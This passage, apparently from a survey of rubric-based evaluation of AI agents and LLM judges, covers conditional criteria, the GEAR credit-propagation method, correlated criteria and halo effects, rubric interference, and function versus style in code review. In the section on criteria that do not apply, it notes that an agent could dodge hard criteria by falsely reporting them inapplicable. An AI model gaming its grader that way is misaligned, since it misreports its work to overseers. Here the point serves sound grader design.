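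This is possible because the last criterion refers to the net worth of "the identified" member. If it had named Kirkpatrick, the agent would have failed again. In a similar example from the paper, one criterion is about finding the right neighborhood and the next is about searching for hotels there. To catch such links, the Universal Verifier checks for dependencies in a separate model call after drafting the rubric. The paper doesn't measure how much this part of the design improves agreement with people.

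Deciding what was reasonable can be hard. In run A, the agent saw a total of $48.20 when it looked up the order and $42.80 when the payments system confirmed the refund. A careful agent would have noticed the difference before writing the email. Failing to notice is arguably a second mistake, and a shop that cares about it could add the criterion "If the confirmed refund differs from the order total, the agent corrects or reports it". Run A would then lose another point, but for a separate mistake.

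### Criteria that do not apply

The new criterion is conditional because it applies only if the two amounts differ. The scoring rule therefore has to cover the case where they match. Suppose instead that the fifth criterion is "If the card has expired, the agent offers store credit", and the card is valid. The table shows how a perfect run and run A score under three rules.

| Rule for the unused criterion | Perfect run | Run A |
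|---|---|---|
| Count it as failed | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Count it as passed | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Leave it out | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Counting an unused criterion as failed penalizes the agent because the customer's card was valid. If it counts as passed, the agent gets a point it didn't earn, and with ten such criteria, run A would score 13/14, or 0.93. The Universal Verifier's rule for conditional criteria is to leave an unused criterion out of both the points earned and the points available, so that it doesn't affect the score.

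A criterion should drop out only when the circumstances make it inapplicable, never because the agent failed to get that far. Suppose the refund agent does nothing. If the criteria about the card and the email drop out because there is no refund, the agent fails on the amount, passes on leaving other orders alone, and scores 0.50, the same as run B. If those two criteria stay in and fail, it scores 0.25.

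The agent also shouldn't decide whether a condition holds, or it could avoid hard criteria by reporting that they don't apply. The Universal Verifier decides from the screenshots. In the task about the cost of a window seat on a direct flight, seven of the 13 points were for finding out whether direct flights existed, so an agent that wrongly reported none could have lost those seven points.

### Reducing credit when an earlier step fails

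Sometimes a failed step makes later work worthless. The user who asked about the singers has no use for Timberlake's net worth, however accurate it is. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, therefore worry about the opposite error, in which a plain sum gives credit for work whose foundation is missing. Their method, GEAR, builds the dependencies into the score:

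1. Before training, a language model reads the task and its rubric and looks for pairs in which one criterion, the child, depends on another, the parent. It has instructions not to link criteria merely because they cover similar subjects.
2. It labels each link a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation. If the parent fails, the child keeps 60%, 20% or none of its credit, respectively. This share is called λ.
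3. A judge scores each criterion separately, giving a number p between 0 and 1.
4. GEAR adjusts each child's score and then takes the usual weighted sum. With one parent, the adjusted score is q = p × (q_parent + (1 − q_parent) × λ). With several parents, it multiplies p by one such factor for each.

For example, suppose a patient asks whether low potassium is causing their symptoms, and a test shows a normal level. The parent criterion requires the answer to explain that the level is normal, and the child criterion requires it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause. The parent is a strong prerequisite, so if an answer reaches the conclusion without the explanation, the child counts for 0.2 instead of 1. If the judge is unsure about the explanation and gives it 0.5, the child counts for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

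GEAR and the Universal Verifier would score the singers task differently. Suppose the task's rubric has three equally weighted criteria: listing the members, identifying the longest last name and reporting that person's net worth. Judging each step on what the agent knew, as the Universal Verifier does, gives 2/3, or 0.67. GEAR with a strong prerequisite gives 1.2/3, or 0.40. As a process score, 0.67 is fairer because the agent made one mistake, but 0.40 is more accurate if the score is meant to reflect how useful the answer is.

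But a link in the wrong place recreates the cascade. If the rubric made the right amount a strong prerequisite for an accurate email, run A's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. An accurate email is still valuable when the amount is wrong, perhaps more so, because it lets the customer spot the error.

### How well GEAR works

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning, changing only how the reward combined the criteria. They compared GEAR with a plain sum and with hard gating, which gives a child criterion no credit if its parent fails. In another version, they wrote the same conditions into the text of the child criteria and used a plain sum. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal tasks, over three training runs each.

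| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, plain sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR did slightly worse than the plain sum when its links were randomly rearranged, so the gain doesn't come from cutting credit in general. When Lv and colleagues regraded the answers with each benchmark's own procedure, GEAR still led the plain sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

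Writing the conditions into the criteria produced more than half of the gain. A developer can do this without changing the scoring software. But the criteria are then no longer atomic, so a failed verdict doesn't show which part was missing.

GEAR also removes credit that it should keep. When the judge found both parent and child satisfied, GEAR kept on average only 27% of the child's credit, compared with 19% for hard gating. On cases that people had labeled, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%. Lv and colleagues had people check 180 of the links, who found 91.7% of them valid, but this doesn't show how many links the model missed.

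An example in GEAR's instructions shows a more dangerous problem. The parent criterion is "Mentions the patient is pregnant", and its child is a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. They are joined by an activation link, so the penalty applies only if the answer meets the parent criterion. Taken literally, this would penalize an answer that mentioned the pregnancy and recommended the drug, but not one that overlooked the pregnancy and recommended it. The condition should be that the patient is pregnant, whether or not the answer says so.

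GEAR does not correct for overlap, because when two criteria restate each other, neither is the parent of the other. If a rubric had three versions of "the amount is right", GEAR would still count all three in full.

### When one mistake does more harm

Sometimes a single mistake deserves several penalties. Suppose the agent misreads order 4417 as 4471, looks up the wrong order, refunds that customer and emails them. Every step after the misreading was reasonable given what the agent believed, so a process score might deduct points only once. But the right customer has no refund, the shop has paid someone who wasn't owed anything, and another order's record is now wrong. The original refund rubric would fail the run on the amount, the card and the other order, which is what most shops would want.

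To decide whether a later failure should count separately, it helps to ask whether it leaves anyone worse off than the earlier failure did alone. Run A's accurate email leaves no one worse off, so the criterion that demands "$48.20" penalizes the agent when there was no further harm. After the misread order, each later step does cause further harm, because it adds a new problem for someone to fix. By this test, a result rubric should count the separate harms, while a process rubric should count the separate mistakes.

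Some benchmarks deliberately let one failure take away credit for other criteria. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, lets designers mark criteria as sequential, so that failing one fails all those after it. *CAP* (2026), which tests browser agents on tasks across several websites, organises criteria in a tree and gives a branch 0 if any of its critical criteria fails. This makes sense if a user wants the price and warranty of a particular laptop and the agent looks up the wrong one. But the branch also gets 0 if the judge wrongly fails a critical criterion, and hard gating's poor results in the GEAR experiments suggest that the effect of such errors can be substantial. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, is more lenient about minor faults and limits the penalty for failing non-critical criteria to 0.3.

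A judge can also create a cascade by checking only some branches of the rubric. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers to break particular criteria, then asked judges to identify exactly the broken criteria. In one version, the judge first picked the branches that seemed to contain a problem and checked only those. If it overlooked a branch, it missed every fault there. When the faults were spread over several branches, one judge's rate of fully correct responses fell from 23.9% to 16.4%. The rate rose to 28.2% when the judge checked every criterion and could also see the headings above each one.

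## Criteria whose verdicts move together

Two criteria can be correlated even without overlap or a cascade, and the right response depends on whether the correlation comes from the work being graded or from the judge.

### Hard orders and bad impressions

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 orders and the judge gives these verdicts on the amount and the card:

| | Card right | Card wrong |
|---|---|---|
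| Amount right | 85 | 5 |
| Amount wrong | 5 | 5 |

The two criteria each fail in 10% of runs. If they were unrelated, both would fail in about one run in 100, but both fail in five. Their correlation is 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is the value for unrelated criteria.

One explanation is that some orders are harder than others. Perhaps 80 of the orders are simple and the agent gets everything right. The other 20 involve several payments on several cards, and the agent gets the amount and the card each right half the time, independently. These assumptions produce the numbers in the table. Pooling runs from a strong agent and a weak one would have a similar effect. In either case, the criteria record separate mistakes, and the shop needs both criteria.

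The judge could also be causing the verdicts to move together. The agent may have used the right card in all five runs that failed both criteria, but the wrong amount may have made the judge harsher about everything else, which is called the halo effect. The table would look the same, but five of its verdicts would be wrong. Finding out which explanation is true would require checking those five runs against the ledger.

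### Traits and indexes

Psychologists who design questionnaires distinguish two kinds of score. In one, every item reflects the same trait. A questionnaire on anxiety might ask whether people worry a lot and whether they find it hard to relax. Anxious people tend to say yes to both, so the designer wants the answers to correlate, and an item that doesn't correlate with the rest probably measures something else. Each item is an imperfect sign of the trait, so averaging several cancels some of the error.

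The other kind is an index, whose items together make up the thing being measured. A home safety inspection might cover the smoke alarm, the wiring and the stair rail. Nobody would drop the wiring from the inspection because it didn't correlate with the alarm. But two items about the alarm would give it double weight, which is the problem with overlap. (The technical terms are "reflective" for trait items and "formative" for index items.)

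A task rubric is usually an index, meaning that its criteria are parts of a good result rather than effects of a single hidden quality. A good refund, for example, consists of the right amount, the right card and an accurate email. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, builds its rubrics this way, breaking each ideal response into atomic criteria and requiring that the score on one not depend on another. This rule applies to how the criteria are graded, so the verdicts can still correlate if strong models meet more of the criteria than weak ones.

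The difference matters when a developer borrows statistics from questionnaire design. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, rises as the items correlate more. A low alpha is a warning sign for an anxiety scale but not for the refund rubric. A developer could most easily raise the refund rubric's alpha by restating the criterion about the amount several times, but that would make the rubric worse.

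Some rubrics combine distinct qualities into an index but also contain a small trait scale, a group of criteria that all reflect one quality. For example, a greeting, an apology and a thank-you are all signs of politeness, so we would expect the criteria for them to correlate, and it makes sense to give the group a single weight.

### A bound on wrong choices

Shen and colleagues, who developed the method for splitting broad criteria, also worked out how to weight correlated criteria. Their judge picks the better of two answers, and they treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which is better. This is the trait model, which suits a choice between two answers better than a refund.

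Let Y be 1 if the first answer is really better and −1 if the second is. The vote of criterion k is then

vote = μₖY + Zₖ

Here μₖ is the criterion's signal, and Zₖ is its noise, the part of the vote that the true answer doesn't explain. A criterion that favors the better answer 75% of the time, with no ties, has a signal of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The noise of all the criteria has a covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much each criterion's noise varies and how far each pair's noise moves together. Provided that every signal is positive and no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise, the weighted vote obeys

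probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The numerator is the square of the total weighted signal, and the denominator is the variance of the total weighted noise. A larger ratio means a lower limit on errors. If two criteria tend to be wrong about the same answers, their noise adds up instead of cancelling, which raises the denominator.

The formula also shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra criteria. If all n criteria have the same signal and noise levels, and every pair's noise has correlation ρ, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent criteria. At a correlation of 0.2, seven criteria are worth 3.2 independent ones, 20 are worth 4.2, and no number is worth more than five. Splitting criteria therefore helps much less than the length of the new rubric suggests, unless the new criteria add new information.

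The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. For the single criterion that is right 75% of the time, it puts the error rate at no more than about 85%, while the true rate is 25%. The bound is useful for comparing sets of weights, though a better ratio doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

### Whitened weights

If the signals were known, the weights Σ⁻¹μ would maximise the ratio. Measuring signals takes labeled pairs of answers, which a developer often doesn't have. Shen and colleagues instead use weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), called whitening, turns the criteria into combinations whose noise is uncorrelated and equally large. Each combination then gets the same weight. They justify this in the appendix as the choice that does best in the worst case, if each whitened combination helps but nobody knows which helps most.

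For example, suppose a rubric has three equally noisy criteria. The noise in the first two has a correlation of 0.8, and the third's noise is uncorrelated with either. Whitening gives each of the first two a raw weight of 1/√(1 + 0.8), or 0.745, and leaves the third at 1. Dividing by the total of 2.49 gives weights of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The table compares these with equal weights and with the best possible weights, assuming all three criteria have the same signal.

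| Weights | First | Second | Third | Ratio in the bound, as a multiple of μ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.96 |
| Whitened | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.07 |
| Best possible | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 2.11 |

Whitening only partly corrects for overlap between criteria. As the correlation between the first two criteria approaches 1, each one's raw weight falls only to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so together they keep about 1.4 times the weight of a single criterion. (At exactly 1, Σ has no inverse and the formula can't be used.) The best possible weights would count the pair once. With three nearly identical criteria, the total is about √3, or 1.7. A refund rubric that stated the amount three times would still overweight it, so a developer has to remove restatements before whitening.

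Whitening also gives negatively correlated criteria extra weight that nothing about the task justifies. If "The email is short" and "The email explains the refund" had a correlation of −0.5, each would get a weight of 0.37, while an unrelated third criterion would get 0.26.

With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with whitening. The difference is about 12 of the 350 pairs, so chance could explain some of it. But whitening also beat equal weights by 2.5 points on PPE, a much larger test, and it beat them on both tests when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

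When the splitting process ran longer, until the filters had rejected 20 proposed criteria instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights stayed at 73.1%. This would be expected if later rounds add criteria that largely repeat earlier ones. However, accuracy reached 72.4% in the main test with weights that a language model chose without correlation data, so much of the 3.3-point gain may not depend on measuring correlation.

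### Separating noise from quality

There is a gap between the theory and the method. In the bound, Σ describes noise only, after the effect of the true answer has been removed. Shen and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled answers, and argue that they can do so because redundancy is a property of the rubric and not of any particular pair of answers. But scores on unlabeled answers contain the signal too. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, then for any two criteria

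observed covariance = μ₁μ₂ + noise covariance

Two criteria that are both good at recognising the better answer will correlate even if their errors are unrelated, and whitening will lower their weights because of that correlation.

Suppose two criteria each favor the better answer 95% of the time, a third does so 55% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their signals are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In unlabeled data, the first two have a correlation of 0.81, and each has a correlation of 0.09 with the third. Whitening gives the three criteria weights of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so the least accurate one counts the most. The ratio in the bound, calculated with the true noise, falls from 2.6 with equal weights to 1.8 with these weights. Any two criteria still outweigh the third, so the new weights would not change any choice here, but they could in a longer rubric.

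Difficulty labels would solve this problem. In the refund example, the correlation of 0.44 disappears if the developer calculates it separately for simple and hard orders. Any correlation that remained among orders of the same difficulty would be worth investigating. A small sample is a separate problem. A rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs of criteria, and eight sample answers are far too few to estimate that many covariances. The resulting covariance matrix would have no inverse.

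The JudgeBench results suggest that shared noise was the larger problem there, perhaps because splitting one broad criterion produces several criteria on the same subject. The results don't show that whitening would suit a task rubric. Whitening would lower the weights of the amount and card criteria because careful agents get both right, and raise the weight of the email criterion, although the shop presumably cares more about the money.

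Because Σ contains variances as well as correlations, whitening also gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts rarely change. A criterion that fails in 1% of runs would get about five times the weight of one that fails in half of them, if neither correlated with any other criterion. "No other order changed" may deserve a high weight, but its weight should depend on how much harm a failure does.

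A training method from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, does the reverse and favors criteria whose results vary most. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion. A criterion's weight is then proportional to

spread of its win rates × sum of (1 − correlation) over all other criteria

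The method mixes these weights with the importance weights written into the rubric. For the three criteria above, with equal spread, the formula gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. In a rubric of three, it counts a pair of perfect duplicates as one criterion. But the correction weakens as the rubric grows, because each criterion's sum includes more unrelated criteria. The pair's combined weight is 1.5 times that of a single criterion in a rubric of five, and 1.9 times in a rubric of 20.

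MatrixReward's correction is still useful because its rubrics have only three to five criteria. But its correlations come from only eight answers, and in a sample that small, two unrelated criteria will often show a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. A good answer also tends to win on every criterion, so criteria can correlate even when they measure different things.

### Halo in essay scores

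Halo is shared noise, so discounting correlated criteria would reduce its effect, but it is better to measure how much halo a judge shows and prevent it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure it in 12 LLM judges. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

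The average correlation between a judge's five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Students who argue well also tend to write correct sentences, so these correlations aren't evidence of halo. To remove such differences, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. If the essays a judge scores higher than predicted on grammar also tend to be the ones it scores higher than predicted on argument, the differences between its actual and predicted scores correlate. The residual halo is the average of these correlations.

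The mean residual halo was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If all of it were error, averaging five scores would reduce error only as much as averaging 2.4 independent scores. Some of it may not be error, because a judge with good reason to rate an essay higher than the other judges did on every competency would produce the same pattern.

It is unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison used trained raters' scores for two sets of American essays. The raters' residual halo was close to zero on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 when pooled. The LLM judges' halo exceeded the pooled value by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10, but they had scored different essays, in a different language and with different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had LLM judges score the American essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed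 both groups' scores in one model.

| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. But the human halo figures had also risen, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the human scores had not changed. This is probably because LLM judges now outnumbered people in the model, so its estimate of an essay's quality mostly followed their scores, and any human disagreement with it looked like halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and acknowledges running the second check only after seeing the first result.

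When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, residual halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays. This comparison doesn't depend on a human baseline, but it doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate.

### Halo between separate calls

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can't remove the halo effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole text each time. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives an example in which a judge had to rate only whether a news summary covered the relevant information. In its reasoning, the judge also marked the summary down for being disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

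To measure this, Li and Chaturvedi use texts that people have already scored on several qualities:

1. For each text, they compare the human score on one quality, such as relevance, with the human scores on the others.
2. They split the texts into a half where these scores are similar and a half where they differ most, with the same mix of relevance scores in both halves.
3. In each half, they calculate how well the judge's relevance scores correlate with the human ones. The difference between the two correlations is the gap.

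If a judge's impression of one quality affects its score on another (the halo effect), the judge should be less accurate when the qualities differ, as in a fluent summary that leaves out the main event, than when they match. Without the halo effect, it should be equally accurate in both cases.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Every model had statistically significant gaps on some qualities, all in the expected direction. Average gaps ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. The most accurate judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, had an average correlation with people of 0.43 and an average gap of 0.15, so halo is large compared with the accuracy of these judges. But the averages ignore the direction of the gaps, so chance alone makes them larger than zero.

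Telling the judge to ignore the other qualities made almost no difference. In a more elaborate remedy, a model deletes remarks about other qualities from the judge's written reasoning, and the judge then scores the text again. This reduced the average gap by only 10% to 15% in the three models tested, with little change in accuracy, so much of the halo effect evidently doesn't depend on those remarks.

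Narrow factual checks did much better. FactScore breaks a summary into small claims and checks each one against the source. Its gap was 0.05 to 0.06, which wasn't statistically significant, while the same models had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22 when they rated the summary's factual consistency as a whole. This is good evidence for criteria that a judge can settle by comparing two facts. Merely turning a broad quality into yes-or-no questions was less reliable, since it reduced the gap on news summaries but increased it on conversations.

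Grading all the qualities in one call widened the gap for two models and narrowed it for one. This mixed result is compatible with the essay results, because a judge's scores can become less correlated with one another without becoming more accurate on the texts where the qualities differ.

### Rubric interference

When a judge grades several criteria in one call, its verdict on one of them can change with the others on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it in four ways:

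- grading a criterion alone and then with the full list
- grading it with a short list and then a longer one
- changing the order of the list
- adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations

In the first test, Qwen3-32B graded medical answers from HealthBench. About 11% of its verdicts changed when it was given the full list of criteria. Because most answers had many criteria, only 36% of answers kept the same verdict on all of them. Randomness can't explain the changes, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the same request was repeated.

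Interference grows with the number of criteria. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria separately and together rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. The order of the criteria also affects scores. When it was shuffled, Qwen3-14B gave an answer the same scores throughout only 26% of the time. One likely cause is that the judge's analysis of the first criterion is in its context when it scores the second.

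Interference can push scores apart, whereas halo pulls them together. In one case, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it graded them together. A developer who looks only for high correlations would miss this problem.

The same paper trains judges to reproduce their own separate verdicts when they grade the full list. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers with identical scores rose from 22% to 59%. But separate verdicts are not always better. On HealthBench, the table shows how often four untrained judges agreed with GPT-4.1:

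| Judge | Separate grading | Joint grading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they graded all the criteria together than when they graded each one separately. Training Qwen3-8B to match its separate verdicts lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 on joint grading from 77.3% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, but these results suggest that related criteria can give a weak judge useful context. For example, a criterion that states the correct dose of a drug could help the judge grade another criterion on whether the advice is safe.

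### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two ways of grading against human judgements. Three inexpensive LLM judges gave about 5,000 verdicts on 1,021 pieces of work from seven benchmarks, first with one request per criterion and then with one request per piece of work, covering the whole rubric. The researchers also repeated about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to see how many verdicts changed when the request stayed the same.

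| Judge | Cost, one criterion at a time | Cost, whole rubric | Verdicts that differed between the two | Verdicts that changed on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Grading one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them all together, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge has to reason about every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated across requests. The cost difference is larger for long rubrics. With ten criteria per dialogue, separate grading with Gemini cost 2.47 times as much.

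The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. Of 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each of nine sets of work, only four showed a statistically significant difference, with two favoring whole-rubric grading and two favoring separate grading. After correction for the number of comparisons, the clearest results were on essays by English learners, where Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points with whole-rubric grading. Both judges had been far too harsh on these essays, and reading the whole rubric made them more lenient, so the gain may have little to do with halo or interference.

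Individual verdicts were less stable than one would expect from the accuracy figures. On the repeated sample, grading the same work the other way changed more verdicts than repeating a request did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The runs were eight days apart, so model updates could explain some of this difference.

The choice also seems to matter little for training. When MatrixReward sent the judge a separate request for each criterion, the trained model averaged 63.02 out of 100 on four benchmarks, compared with 62.23 when a single request covered all the criteria.

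Separate grading is worth its modest extra cost when a developer will act on individual verdicts, for example to find out whether the refund agent has more trouble with amounts or with emails. For an average over many runs, whole-rubric grading is often good enough, but the developer has to use the same criteria in the same order for every system. If someone adds a fifth criterion to the refund rubric halfway through a comparison, the judge's verdicts on the original four may change, so the judge has to grade the earlier runs again.

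## Functional success and style

A fifth criterion for the refund rubric might be "The email greets the customer by name". This is a style criterion, which concerns how the output is presented or phrased, including its tone, length or formatting. The original four are functional criteria, which concern whether the output, or the agent's changes to the world, achieve the task's purpose. A developer could reasonably want to score only functional criteria, but would need a way to tell the two kinds apart, and some qualities that look like style greatly affect what the user can do.

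### A working test

One way to tell whether a criterion is functional or stylistic is to ask whether the user could do less with a result that failed it. If so, the criterion is functional, even if it is about wording or layout. The same criterion can be functional in one task and stylistic in another.

A bold heading is decoration in a two-paragraph answer, but readers of a 200-page manual need headings to find sections. A word processor builds its table of contents from text marked as a heading. If an agent only makes the text large and bold, the page looks the same, but the section is missing from the table of contents and a blind person's screen reader can't jump to it. For the manual, "Section titles use heading styles" is therefore a functional criterion, while "Section titles are blue" is a stylistic one.

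The success of a condolence letter depends mostly on its tone. Suppose a manager asks for a letter to the family of an employee who has died. A draft that opens with "I hope you're having a great week" is useless, even if every name and date is right.

Whether variable names in code count as style or function depends on how the code will be used. A program runs equally well with a value named "x1" or "refund_total", so the names are a matter of style if the user wants one figure from a script and will then delete it. They are functional if colleagues have to maintain the program for years, because unclear names make it slower and riskier to change.

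A report's length usually affects its usefulness only past some limit. A manager with ten minutes before a meeting can't use a 60-page report, but can use six pages about as well as five. A criterion that states the limit is better than one that rewards shorter reports in general.

Developers should apply this test strictly, because almost any improvement helps someone a little. To call a criterion functional, a developer should be able to name something the user couldn't do without it, such as find the safety instructions. It isn't enough that the output would read less well. The developer also has to decide who the user is. A curt refund email doesn't hurt the staff member and gives the customer the same information as a polite one, but the shop's owner may lose a customer over it.

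### The argument for scoring function only

The case for leaving style out of the score has three premises:

1. The score should say whether the user got what they asked for.
2. Style doesn't affect whether they did.
3. Verdicts on style are less reliable than verdicts on function, and easier to game.

If all three hold, style criteria add only noise to the score. In the refund task, they could rank a failed run above a successful one. Suppose someone adds four style criteria to the original four, all with equal weight: the email greets the customer by name, thanks them, has fewer than 80 words and has no spelling mistakes. In run C, the agent refunds the right amount to the wrong card and writes an email that meets all four style criteria. In run D, it gets everything right, but the whole email reads "Refunded $48.20." Run C fails only on the card and scores 7/8, or 0.88. Run D fails on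 the greeting and the thanks and scores 6/8, or 0.75.

### What users ask for

One objection to the first premise is that users often ask for a style. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM judges, takes its criteria from six benchmarks of instruction following. These criteria include whether a travel video script keeps a friendly tone throughout, whether every sentence is in the future tense, and whether the model answers like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. A score that ignored such criteria would not measure whether users got what they asked for.

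A defender of the argument can accept this and keep the premise. If the user asked for a friendly script, a dry one is less useful, so the tone is functional in that task. The argument then covers only style that nobody requested and the task doesn't need. This makes it more plausible, but much narrower than a ban on criteria about tone, length and formatting.

Another objection is that people other than users read scores. A shop choosing between two agents that both handle refunds correctly may prefer the one that writes better emails, and a purely functional score wouldn't show the difference. This is a good reason to measure style, but not to combine it with function in a single score.

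### Code that works but that nobody accepts

The second premise has been the hardest to defend since researchers tested it on software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source projects and, like SWE-Bench Pro, uses automated tests to decide whether an agent's fix works. In results from March 2026, four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents as if they had been submitted normally. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The fixes came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems, and 265 of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

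Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the same projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

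The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes didn't solve the problem or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were of poor quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing fixes. On many problems where earlier models would have failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

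Only the rejections for quality count against the premise that style doesn't matter. If a fix has bugs that the tests missed, better functional criteria would have caught them. The figure of one half therefore overstates how much style matters. Still, if a fix works but the project won't accept it, the project still has the problem until someone rewrites the fix.

Some of these rejections may reflect the maintainers' taste. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes in the baseline, all of which their own projects had once accepted. They also rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches. But when the researchers counted every AI fix rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness about finishing touches can't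 explain most of the gap.

The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. In other respects the review was generous, since the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests. The researchers don't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and expect that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the results are limited evidence of how current agents would do. They do show that tests of whether code works can pass a lot of code that maintainers don't want.

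The tests here rarely rejected valid fixes, unlike the over-strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem.

### Acceptance as a standard

Acceptance works poorly as a score outside a controlled review, because projects turn down work for many reasons. Annotators for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) read the discussions around 353 rejected code changes that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Only 35.7% of the rejections followed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, for example because someone else had already fixed the problem or the discussion had gone quiet. The other 33.1% had no visible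 explanation.

The choice of measure can change which agent ranks higher. Projects accepted 71% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex and 54% of those from Devin, another coding agent. But clear failures made up 48% of Codex's sampled rejections and only 24% of Devin's. Multiplying these shares by each agent's rejection rate suggests that about 14% of all Codex changes and 11% of all Devin changes were clear failures, which puts Devin ahead on this measure. These are rough estimates from small samples, and the unexplained rejections could change them.

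This objection is much weaker against the review by the four maintainers. They worked on a private copy of each project, where nobody else was fixing the same problem, and they had to give a verdict and a reason.

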